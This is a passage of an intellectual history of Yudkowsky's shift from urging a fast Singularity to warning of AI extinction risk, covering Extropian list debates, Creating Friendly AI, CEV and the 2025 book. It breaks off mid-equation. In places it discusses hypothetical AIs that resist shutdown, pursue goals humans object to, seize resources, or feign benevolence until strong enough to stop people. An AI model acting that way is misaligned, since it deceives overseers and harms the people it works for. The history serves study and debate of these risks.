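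Thirteen people sent comments. Three were novelists (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick), and most of the others were regulars on the list, including Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Hanson had also invited Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, who had first described an intelligence explosion, but none of them contributed.

Yudkowsky was the only one of the thirteen who argued for reaching the Singularity quickly. Brin's reasoning was closest to his. Brin thought a singularity of some kind was likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He saw weapons of mass destruction spreading to smaller and smaller groups, and expected disaster unless sanity and wisdom spread rapidly too. Unlike Yudkowsky, who looked to a machine for these qualities, Brin looked to open, accountable institutions.

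Vinge admitted feeling "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and said that this was a reason to be careful with it. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was good and nearly inevitable. Vinge noted that many of the most successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true, and added that they sometimes are. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about speed. He expected an extremely fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. One of the few developments he considered really deadly was a hard takeoff during an arms race, in which two states each believed the first to reach superintelligence would win for good and took growing risks in the final hours.

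The open debate soon lost focus. On 11 September Hanson complained that people kept listing possibilities and that no single view got enough criticism. He had tried to keep the discussion on Vinge's version and thought he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that he did not see the problem. Five days later, after Vinge's clarification, Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and gave up. He said he had been wrong to think Vinge's idea was specific enough to keep a discussion on topic.

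Because Hanson had designed the event around Vinge's predictions, participants spent far more time on whether a Singularity would happen, and how fast, than on whether anyone should try to speed it up. On 18 September, Hanson discussed the opening of Yudkowsky's essay, but only as an argument about economic growth. Yudkowsky answered most of his other critics in *Singularity Analysis*, on his website, where the 1,500-word limit did not apply.

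That same day, Yudkowsky sent the list a parody of the whole debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". Vinge, a mathematician, sees models breaking down. Drexler sees complete control over matter, and Hanson sees something contrary to the laws of economics that must therefore proceed at "a rapid but knowable pace". The science-fiction writers have watched governments mismanage the space program, so they expect a lack of infrastructure to defeat the superintelligent. Yudkowsky also included himself, writing that he had exalted the Singularity above all other things "because he loved intelligence".

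The parody is partly right. More had made the same observation in his comment, where he wrote that computer scientists find it easier than economists to imagine an overnight transformation. But a person's trade does not explain everything. Hanson had spent years in AI research before he turned to economics, and More, who relied on economic arguments, was a philosopher. The parody also treats every bias as equally harmless, although a programmer who wrongly launches a superintelligence could do more harm than an economist who wrongly expects slow change.

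### The comparison with religion

Most of the members who compared the Singularity to religion took it seriously. Brin placed it in a long history of attempts to rise above the human condition. People had tried prayer, moral behaviour and mental discipline, and in the past century some had tried technical knowledge. He called this last approach "techno-transcendentalism", and his examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He saw contempt for existing society and a hope of salvation outside it in many of these movements, and he thought this appealed to bright people whom society had treated unkindly.

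Broderick, who had written a book on the subject, regretted that the predicted dates fell so close to the millennium. He asked whether the whole idea was a "cargo-cult delusion", after the Pacific islanders who were said to build imitation airstrips to attract planes full of goods. He did not think it was, but he wanted "hard thinking and public dialogue" in place of reverence. He also quoted Sandberg's worry that the idea "fits in too well with our memetic receptors", meaning that people are ready to believe it before looking at the evidence. More thought the Singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that an idea with so much appeal needed especially careful criticism.

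Yudkowsky's language encouraged the comparison. In his comment he called the last stage of the Singularity the "Techno-Rapture". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted as the open debate began, he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater, giving meaning to all our dead ancestors". He wrote that his dedication hardly changed as the chances of the darker outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

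That last remark is the most damaging, because a policy ought to depend on how likely it is to kill everyone. But Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that his only reward might be a painful death for himself and everyone he loved, and he distrusted his earlier view because it had promised him what he wanted. This does not fit the usual explanation that believers in the Singularity are comforting themselves. He seems more like a believer who values sacrifice than one who looks forward to heaven. When Horgan asked him years later whether he was religious, he said no, and that humanity should treat religion as a mistake, say "Oops" and move on.

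A forecast's resemblance to religion cannot show that it is wrong. People have often predicted the end of the world for bad reasons, but physicists who worried about nuclear war in 1950 had good ones. The resemblance is still a reason to check the evidence more strictly than usual, as Sandberg had asked in 1996. Vinge suspected that he had taken up the subject in the hope that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and he thought that any thinker who denied such a bias was deceiving himself. McCluskey suggested renaming the Singularity "the transcendence" to make the discussion more sober. Vinge liked the new name but noticed that it also sounded religious.

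### More's Surge

More's "Surge" meant progress faster than anyone was used to, but without a sudden break. He thought even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would depend on slower people and organisations, so it would become part of the wider economy and speed it up a little, but would have to work mostly at the economy's pace.

His evidence was the recent history of computers. Businesses had used them for decades, but productivity had visibly improved only in the previous few years, once companies had reorganised their work around the new machines. Early in the century, factory owners had likewise gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. More thought that the pace of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everybody else, and that a lone one would make little difference. He thought superintelligence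 would most likely come from joining people and machines more closely, in which case it might spread widely and have a larger effect.

These precedents are good evidence about tools that people have to learn to use, but weaker evidence about a mind that could set up its own laboratories and companies. Benford had also argued that any breakaway group would depend on the rest of humanity. Vinge replied that such beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure, and More partly allowed for this when he wrote that physical change would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" came first.

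If More was right, the case for speed is much weaker. In Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, a superintelligence had days to head off a nanotechnological war, and one that had to raise money and negotiate with suppliers would be too late. Its benefits would also come gradually, so a year's delay at the start would cause fewer deaths than the daily death rate implies. But a Surge would also give people more time to correct mistakes, which makes an early start less dangerous.

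### Survival, freedom and the arguments of 1999

In January 1999 Chris Wolcomb started a thread called "Singularity: Just Say No!" Wolcomb saw the Singularity as "a direct assault on my freedom and desires" and proposed, perhaps not quite seriously, an Anti-Singularity Party that would stop people from building seed AIs. Wolcomb argued that if the builders could force everyone else to be absorbed or weeded out, everyone else could use force to stop them.

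This objection came from inside Extropian thought. *Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991) had argued that transhumanists must consider limits on how they pursued their goals, and that respect for spontaneous order should be one of them. In September 1996, More planned to fold spontaneous order into a broader principle of "Self-Ownership", which also covered voluntary relationships and self-direction, but he eventually replaced it with "Open Society", as he reported in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998). Under any of these names, the principle is hard to reconcile with a small team launching a mind that takes charge of the planet within days.

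Sandberg partly agreed with Wolcomb. He blamed the way people on the list talked about the Singularity, which he found "surprisingly" defeatist and collectivist for a movement that wanted individuals to control their own lives. He imagined a visit to "Uncle Eli's Shop of Technological Determinism", where a customer asks for a history without a Singularity and learns that the shop doesn't stock any. He thought Vinge had meant something closer to a "Swell", which lifts all of society, than to a "Spike", in which a few take over. But he rejected Wolcomb's remedy, because using force to prevent force went against the movement's libertarian principles. He suggested instead that individuals enhance themselves enough to resist being absorbed.

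Others looked for a way to make the event safer. Billy Brown thought that laws of nature would decide whether the first capable AI quickly became superintelligent, so the only useful thing people could do was make sure their seed AIs were "sane". Wolcomb then moved towards this view, and wrote that everyone had to take responsibility for how people created seed AIs. Wolcomb also wanted as many people as possible to have nanotechnology early, so that any malign group would face hundreds of benign ones. This Extropian solution relied on competition instead of control, and it would fail if attack was much easier than defence, as Yudkowsky believed.

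Den Otter objected for the simpler reason that he wanted to live. In March 1999, he wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". He proposed that a small group pool its money and brainpower, develop uploading, and upload all its members simultaneously so that none could get ahead of the others. Michael Lorrey thought that someone would have to go first, and suggested choosing that person with lie detectors and an oath of office. Den Otter answered that rich and powerful candidates could cheat the tests, and that even a kind person might become murderous after being uploaded.

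Yudkowsky argued that speed was the better choice even for someone who cared only about himself. If den Otter trusted no Power except himself, other people would reason the same way, and they would all sabotage one another. At most one person in six billion could win. Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance at no more than one in a hundred, even with great effort, so an AI would be the better bet if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of being kind. In January 2000 den Otter said that the chance of superintelligences killing everyone was "much greater than 50%", but by Yudkowsky's reasoning even a 95 per cent chance would not have been a reason to wait.

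This is a good answer to den Otter's plan, but it compares only two gambles. A selfish person could also live out an ordinary life while other people worked on making AI safer. Yudkowsky dismissed that possibility because he expected a war first. Den Otter quoted him in March 1999 as giving humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of "making it". Yudkowsky's argument from self-interest therefore depended on the same forecast about nanotechnology as the rest of his case.

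That July, den Otter called the AI approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and wondered why such fierce individualists were "so eager to throw themselves at the mercy of some machine". A member named Paul agreed, and said this issue had alienated him from the movement more than anything else. He felt he and den Otter were in the minority. Yudkowsky replied that uploading would not reach ordinary people until around 2060, so den Otter would have to keep him from writing an AI for forty years.

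That summer More joined the argument and disagreed with both men. He did not want anyone, including himself, to have total control, and he thought that even superintelligent beings would gain from cooperation. But he also preferred enhancing humans to building independent AIs. He had no interest in being superseded by something better and wrote, "I want to *become* something better." Yudkowsky answered on 1 August that it was "not my job" to care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, since the first superintelligences would know best. More wanted to take part in the future himself, while Yudkowsky wanted the right future to happen whether or not it included him, so better estimates of when each technology would arrive could not have settled their disagreement.

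### Lists for people who already agreed

Supporters of the Singularity had their own mailing list from 1999. "Singularitarian" originally meant someone who believed in the concept, but Yudkowsky narrowed it to someone who works to bring the event about. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he openly tried "to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme". He also wrote that people's beliefs about the Singularity should not greatly affect what they did, so people who expected a comprehensible future could work with those who expected an unknowable one. This kept the group together but played down the questions Hanson had tried to get people to examine.

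A second list, SL4, followed in early 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level 4", from Yudkowsky's scale ranking people by the most extreme technology they could discuss calmly. Uploading and nanotechnology were at level 3, and the Singularity was at level 4. Members could assume that superintelligence was coming and argue about what to do, without defending the premise to every newcomer. This made technical discussion easier, but it also makes agreement on SL4 poor evidence of what futurists in general thought. The list attracted some people from the earlier debates. In January 2002, Clemmensen mentioned there that he had lost his 1996 paper, and Broderick, who had kept a copy, posted it.

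### Later histories and gaps in the record

Jon Evans's series *Extropia's Children* (2022) traces the rationalist community, effective altruism and the AI safety movement back to the Extropians list. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all argued on the list years before those movements existed, which supports his account. But people who later became famous are easier to follow than people who drifted away, and a history that begins with the famous ones can make a list whose members often quarrelled look like the start of a single project.

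Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the movements in the acronym (transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) share roots in twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build human-level AI. Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people who disagree about most things. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already complained in 2023 that it doesn't account for transhumanists on the political left.

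The old posts offer some support to each side. Yudkowsky's writings on enhancement proposed altering children's brains to produce gifted specialists, and in 1999 he named "the legalities" as an obstacle. But he did not propose deciding who should have children, which was the core of the eugenicists' programme. The posts also count against treating Extropianism and singularitarianism as one ideology, since More, Sandberg and den Otter all objected to central parts of Yudkowsky's position.

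The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and space settlement offer believers a form of transcendence, and that the science behind them is weak. The first criticism was common on the list in the 1990s, and Brin and More made it even though they hoped for much of the same future. Transhumanists have conceded other criticisms. In *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), someone answering a list of complaints about the movement agreed that libertarian ideologues were "frustrating and prevalent" in it, and that transhumanists underestimated how much of the important technology would come from ordinary companies, universities and governments.

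These accounts don't show how many Extropians supported the case for speed. The archive preserves only what people posted, and frequent posters are seldom typical of the membership. Paul thought that most members favoured AI, while Sandberg's complaints suggest that many were enthusiastic about the Singularity without having thought much about how to reach it. Private emails and conversations at conferences are mostly lost, as are the views of people who only read. Some readers were not on the list at all, such as the philosopher David Chalmers, who first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

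A 2013 book chapter reprinted part of Hanson's collection with comments by eight people, but not Yudkowsky, the only contributor who wanted to hurry. Readers who know the debate only from that chapter will miss his view. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a much later debate at which More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met again. By then Yudkowsky was warning that if anyone built a superintelligence, everyone would die.

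## How Yudkowsky came to reject his own argument

Yudkowsky gave up the case for speed one premise at a time, between 2000 and about 2003. The main source is a series of posts he wrote in September 2008 for Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson had started. He calls his past selves "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001" and is scathing about both. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he said that he did not trust his reconstruction of the old arguments and that rereading his early work was "too much pain". In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he added that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. Enough of his writing from those years survives to check his account.

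### The institute and its first donor

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who funded it, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says the founders originally wanted to accelerate AI and turned to its risks in 2005.

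The Singularity Institute's founders both wanted AI soon and thought theirs would be safe. A satirical forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes their web page of October 2000, which asked whether transhuman minds would be friendly to humanity. For their own design, they answered "Yes", and wrote that otherwise the institute would not exist. They expected to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky still described its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity", in an announcement that Foresight Institute published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. But he also wrote that the institute was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI, his term for AI deliberately designed to be good for humans, to other projects.

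In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky later traced this concern to an awkward question about his own argument. In 2000 he believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to oppose it. Then he wondered whether some people might want an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless". His immediate answer was that if nothing is right, respecting their wishes isn't right either. But people with such wishes would already have a reason to support a rival project, before anyone knew whether life had a meaning.

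One of those people was probably Brian Atkins. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for something Atkins would have opposed if he had understood it, and Yudkowsky thought he should always be able to pass a lie detector test. So he began to work out, as a backup, what goals to give an AI in case superintelligences did not find their own by pure logic.

The backup undermined his claim that people lose nothing if there is no objective good. But this idea was less new than he remembered. Bostrom had told him in February 1999 that rational people act on the preferences they actually have, and Yudkowsky had conceded in 1998 that from a "selfish" point of view he might be suicidally wrong. The difference in 2000 may simply have been that someone with such preferences was funding him.

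### "Creating Friendly AI"

The backup grew into a document of nearly 300 pages, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky (2001) told designers to assume the worst case, in which the AI goes from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology, and cannot be shut down. The programmers make fundamental philosophical errors in this scenario, yet must avoid even one mistake they cannot undo. In 1999 he had hoped for a very fast takeoff because it would leave no time for misuse, but he now treated that speed as a reason for care.

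Yudkowsky divided the problem of making an AI friendly into three parts: Friendship content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how an AI learns them) and structure (what makes it want to learn them). He thought mistakes in content posed little risk if the AI wanted to correct them. For content, he assumed that an AI should try to fulfil people's requests and never cause involuntary pain, death or alteration. In his most extreme scenario, a superintelligence he called the Sysop would run all the matter in human space like a computer's operating system. Harming people without their permission would then be as impossible as breaking a law of physics.

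Suppose a programmer accidentally types a minus sign and tells an AI that healthy people are bad. An AI that takes its goals as final will keep the minus sign, because removing it would lead to more healthy people. Yudkowsky's AI would trace the minus sign to a typing error and restore what the programmer meant. Under this principle, which he called "causal validity semantics," a goal is only as valid as the process that produced it. If the programmers got "a horrible sinking sensation" about the whole design, the AI should treat that as evidence too, even against the principle itself.

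He kept much of his old faith in self-correction. He expected an AI to use its philosophy to notice an arbitrary goal and "causal-rewrite it out of existence", much as he had expected in 1998. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. He also kept a weaker form of the old safety feature. He hoped that if an AI lost its entire philosophy, all its desires would fall to zero and it would shut down, provided the programmers had set this up in advance.

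But the standard for judging goals now came from people. Yudkowsky admitted that no argument from an AI's human origins would "prove desirability to an arbitrary general intelligence". He wrote that people want a meaning of life "that can be explained to a rock", and he had none to offer. He would still take an objective morality if he could get one, but his design now relied on the programmers to build a mind that wanted correction, rather than on goodness to move every intelligent mind. He described what such a mind would do but had no program that did it, and he called his main conclusion "still very tentative".

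Yudkowsky is least fair to his younger self when he recalls 2001. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that he had not yet admitted to being wrong "in any important sense" that year, and that Friendly AI was a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. But in June 2001 he wrote that he had spent "at least one or two years" relying entirely on the possibility of objective morality before changing his mind, and that he now regarded it as "simply being one of the possibilities".

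Yudkowsky also gave a different reason at the time, in a footnote that doesn't mention Atkins. He explained that even an objective morality might need some starting content, which people would have to supply. Once he saw this, he could accept that there might be no objective morality and still ask which goals were worth having. Both explanations may be true, since his worry about a donor could have started the work that led him to the technical point.

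Yudkowsky's memory of his haste is more accurate. He recalled that he had still wanted to "charge in, guns blazing", and had repeated the usual arguments against relinquishing technology. The institute formally began work on Flare in July 2001, five weeks after he published *Creating Friendly AI*, whose table of contents marks both regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign. In 2008 he cited dropping the open-source plan as one way the new danger had at least changed his strategy. But in the note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he explained that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and he had dropped the plan because he saw a quicker way.

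### What an optimiser does

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how evolution had produced human intelligence. After he posted a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* online, a reader named Emil Gilliam said that Yudkowsky's AI looked a lot like his account of the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for people to build, because they wouldn't understand it.

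He says that a science-fiction story he never finished broke this attachment. Its plot involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without thought or evolution. Until then he had treated minds and natural selection as opposites. The third example made him ask what all three had in common, and he concluded that each squeezes the future into "a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

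The definition doesn't mention wanting or understanding. People ask whether an AI's goals are wise, or whether it will realise that its programmers meant something else, but nobody would ask this about the effect in the story, which only makes certain things happen. Yudkowsky now saw a mind in the same way, as a model that predicts the results of actions and a utility function that gives each result a number. The mind weights each number by the probability of that result, adds these up for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. He had used the same calculation in 1999 to choose between possible futures.

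He had missed that intelligence improves only a mind's chances of getting what it values. Suppose plan A has a 90 per cent chance of filling a warehouse with paperclips and a 10 per cent chance of saving a village, while plan B has the chances reversed. A mind that values the paperclips at 1 and the village at 0 scores the plans at 0.9 and 0.1, and chooses A. A mind with the opposite values chooses B. The two minds agree on every fact. If both become more intelligent and find plans that work 99.9 per cent of the time, they will be more reliable at making paperclips and saving villages, respectively. Neither will learn any reason to swap its values for the other's.

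A utility function can refer to things the mind has yet to discover, so an AI told to pursue whatever is truly good would change its behaviour as it learned more. The interim goal system was based on roughly this idea. But somebody still has to specify what would count as finding the answer, and Yudkowsky had specified only a goal that would compel any mind. If no such goal exists, the AI would search forever, collecting things useful for any goal it might find. He concluded that his old design would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

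Yudkowsky found a related mistake in his wager, which left meaningless worlds out of the calculation. He had treated utility as a kind of substance that the universe might lack, so that every outcome in a world without meaning had a utility of zero and the outcomes cancelled out. But they would cancel out just as well if each had a utility of 100. A utility function only represents which outcomes somebody prefers, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change those preferences. Atkins's preference for staying alive is still a preference, whether or not it is objectively right.

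Yudkowsky had already discussed the dangerous case in *Creating Friendly AI*, which describes a sceptic's story about an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and kills everyone while turning the solar system into computers. He answered that everyone in the audience knows this is unfriendly, and that designers might avoid such disasters if they could build an AI that fully understood why. But the AI might understand exactly why people objected and carry on anyway. He partly recognised this in 2001, since his "structure" problem is about making the AI want to learn. By his own account, however, he was not sure at the time that a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips.

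Yudkowsky's recollection of his earlier beliefs also needs correcting. In 2008 he wrote that he had once considered any movement towards superintelligence "a pure good without a hint of danger". That cannot be literally true, because in 1998 he wrote that the Powers might take humanity apart for its atoms. He had considered the possibility of extinction, but assumed that a superintelligence would only cause it for an excellent reason. In 2002 he admitted to himself that his design would instead "pointlessly wipe out the human species".

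### Stopping

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates this realisation to late 2002 and says that it finally made him stop. He had planned to start writing the AI as soon as he had the money. Now he admitted to himself that he did not yet know how, which he describes as very hard to do in a field where people judge one another by their code.

He also rejected his argument for hurrying, which was that a careful project that waits will lose to a careless one. He saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", since a design can be better than its rivals and still be unsafe. Having an excellent reason to take a risk doesn't prevent the harm. He had never really believed that the future could be lost, and he compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, interprets Yudkowsky's mature outlook as a basic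 mistrust of Nature and of "bare intelligence", which Yudkowsky had trusted more than anything else in 1996.

The landmine comparison assumes that standing still is safe, but nanotechnology or a careless rival might kill everyone before anyone can prove that the ground ahead is safe. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made this objection in the comments. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than making it powerful, so anyone who insisted on both would probably not be first. He also thought that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness could not be a separate module, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI", and that nobody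 could see what the problem required while worrying about how long it would take.

His messages suggest a less complete break. Another commenter quoted one from 9 December 2002, in which he said he would gladly share his ideas about enhancing human intelligence with anyone who had $100 million a year for it, but he thought humanity was not interested enough, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking". In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. The institute cancelled Flare that year. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final change to 2003. These messages fit that date at least as well as late 2002.

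The institute was even slower to change how it presented itself. In April 2004, Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* quoted a description of it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Yudkowsky had stopped hurrying to write code, but he still meant to build the first superintelligence once he knew how.

### "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

If intelligence does not supply good goals, the builders have to, but Yudkowsky did not trust them to write a list of the right ones. In a 2010 paper, he and his colleagues pointed out that an AI programmed with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. People expect their values to keep improving, but most random changes would make those values worse.

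Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. He published the proposal in 2004 as "Collective Volition" and soon renamed it "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He explained the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will ask for box A, but a friend who knows it is in box B will hand over box B. The AI was to correct humanity's larger wishes in the same way, then act where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

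The proposal keeps the part of the 1996 argument that says wiser minds are better judges of what to do, but those minds are now improved versions of the people who have to live with the result. It also addresses the problem that had bothered him in 2000. One of his aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the first AI, so the programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's. *Creating Friendly AI* had already contained a version of this idea, in which the AI would rely on traits shared by nearly all humans and ignore those peculiar to its programmers.

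The proposal has serious difficulties even in theory. People's wishes may not converge however much they learn, or the outcome may depend on the order in which they learn things. The programmers also have to decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person, and whose wishes to include. People today may hate a very wise result, and nobody could easily distinguish it from one caused by a bug. Someone also has to make an AI pursue the result, which is the problem *Creating Friendly AI* had left open. On his website, Yudkowsky describes the paper as a rough attempt to say what people could ask of a Friendly AI if they knew how to build one. By 2022 he thought the goal was far too complicated for a first superintelligence.

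### How the institute's aims changed

Timelines collects the purposes that the institute reported to the tax authorities:

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying general AI and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
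| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

Building an AI went from being the Singularity Institute's whole purpose to a last resort. In 1999 Yudkowsky said that people were in no position to be picky about the kind of Singularity they got. In 2011 the institute listed precision among its values, and wrote that people could solve the most important problems only by "picking the exactly correct answer". It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, after selling its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

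Yudkowsky had not given up on building a superintelligence. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". Legg's forecast proved more accurate, as other organisations with far more money built the leading AI systems. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research.

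By then Yudkowsky had long disowned his early writings. His website describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which covers both *Creating Friendly AI* and the 1996 essay. He told Horgan that he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings, and that "outcomes are not good by default". He also said that if moral internalism, the belief he had abandoned, were true, all sufficiently advanced AIs would be nice and his institute's work would never have been necessary.

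Yudkowsky had also reversed his argument about stability. Like Bostrom, he now expected that a mind able to rewrite itself would keep its original motives, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had become the institute's executive director in 2015, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", it will kill everyone. Engineers now adjust billions of numbers until an AI performs well in training, rather than writing its goals into code, and they cannot read off what goals it has acquired. Evolution "trained" humans to have children in much the same way, yet humans invented contraception and sugar-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with equally surprising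 goals, to use the resources people need to live, and to win any conflict.

Much of this would have been familiar to the Extropians. Yudkowsky still thinks superintelligence is possible, perhaps close, and powerful enough to determine the future by itself. But the book is gloomier than his earlier work. The optimiser he described in 2008 had a utility function that a programmer could at least try to write correctly, and programmers can't do this with trained systems.

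Yudkowsky's remedy is also new. In 2008 he still thought that opponents of regulation were mostly right about the harm it does, and he told Horgan that he did not see how any law could delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He and Soares now want an international treaty to halt the work, with governments monitoring large collections of AI chips and prepared to use force against a data centre that breaks the rules. His opinion of governments has not improved much, but leading AI systems now need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. He and Soares would use some of the time gained to make people smarter, the project he had announced alongside his essay in 1996.

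### Whether he swapped one overconfident position for another

In 2008, a reader named Cormac asked Yudkowsky how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac added that Yudkowsky admitted his mistakes openly but wrote like someone who had never made any. Ben Garfinkel develops this complaint in his 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else and invented many of the arguments, but he finds a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, including the forecasts about nanotechnology. In later comments, Garfinkel said he would either drop his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*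 praised Yudkowsky and Soares's work in philosophy as a real achievement for people without formal training, but called their confidence about AI doom "genuinely crazy".

Yudkowsky has several answers. He has written that anything he wrote before about 2003 is the work of a kid who had not yet learned about research on biases in human judgement. He told Horgan that nobody can forecast facts about AI by psychoanalysing the people who make predictions. He and Soares also argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not, such as an ice cube melting in hot tea. In their view, nearly all the goals an AI might have would be fatal to humans, so predicting disaster takes no more confidence than predicting that a lottery ticket will lose.

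The answer about Yudkowsky's age is only partly convincing, because he was 23 when he changed his mind and some of Garfinkel's examples are from later. The argument depends mainly on the lottery comparison, which assumes that training picks goals more or less at random from a vast range. Developers who train a system on human writing and reward it for helping people are not picking its goals at random. They may still fail to give it the goals they intend, and good behaviour is weak evidence that they have succeeded, since a dangerous AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop. But this is a reason to be uncertain about the system's goals, which does not support the near-certainty expressed in the book's title.

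His policy can be justified with less certainty of disaster than his title implies. If someone puts the risk at 20 per cent and thinks a pause would halve it, a delay of about thirteen years is justified at today's death rate, even if only people now alive count. Justifying a ban that might last for generations requires either a much higher estimate of the risk or, as in "Astronomical Waste", concern for people who do not yet exist.

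## Later advocates of speed and the premises they share with the 1996 essay

By the time Yudkowsky called for a ban on superintelligence, others were arguing for speed, though few shared his old hope that a smarter mind would find the meaning of life. The pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He and another user, bayeslord, set out its premises that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, also argued for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, expects AI to succeed humanity and wants people to welcome it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted a milder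 transformation in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025.

| Case | What would make the outcome good | Who would be in charge | Why hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996–1999 | Smarter minds find out what is right and do it | The new minds | People die every day, and nanotechnology may kill everyone first |
| Effective accelerationism | Physics and competition favour growing intelligence | Whatever adapts best | A civilisation that stands still fails |
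| Andreessen | Markets reward whatever serves people | Humans | Delay costs lives |
| Sutton | Succession is progress for the universe, though it could go badly | AIs or augmented humans | No particular reason |
| Altman | Developers solve alignment, then everyone gets access | Humans, who set broad limits | Faster science and greater wealth |

### Physics and markets in place of moral truth

Jezos and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. On their account, life spreads because it is good at this, intelligence helps life find more energy, and capitalism moves resources to whoever uses them best. The goal of e/acc is to follow the "will of the universe"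 and speed up this process.

The exponential comes from a theorem that compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

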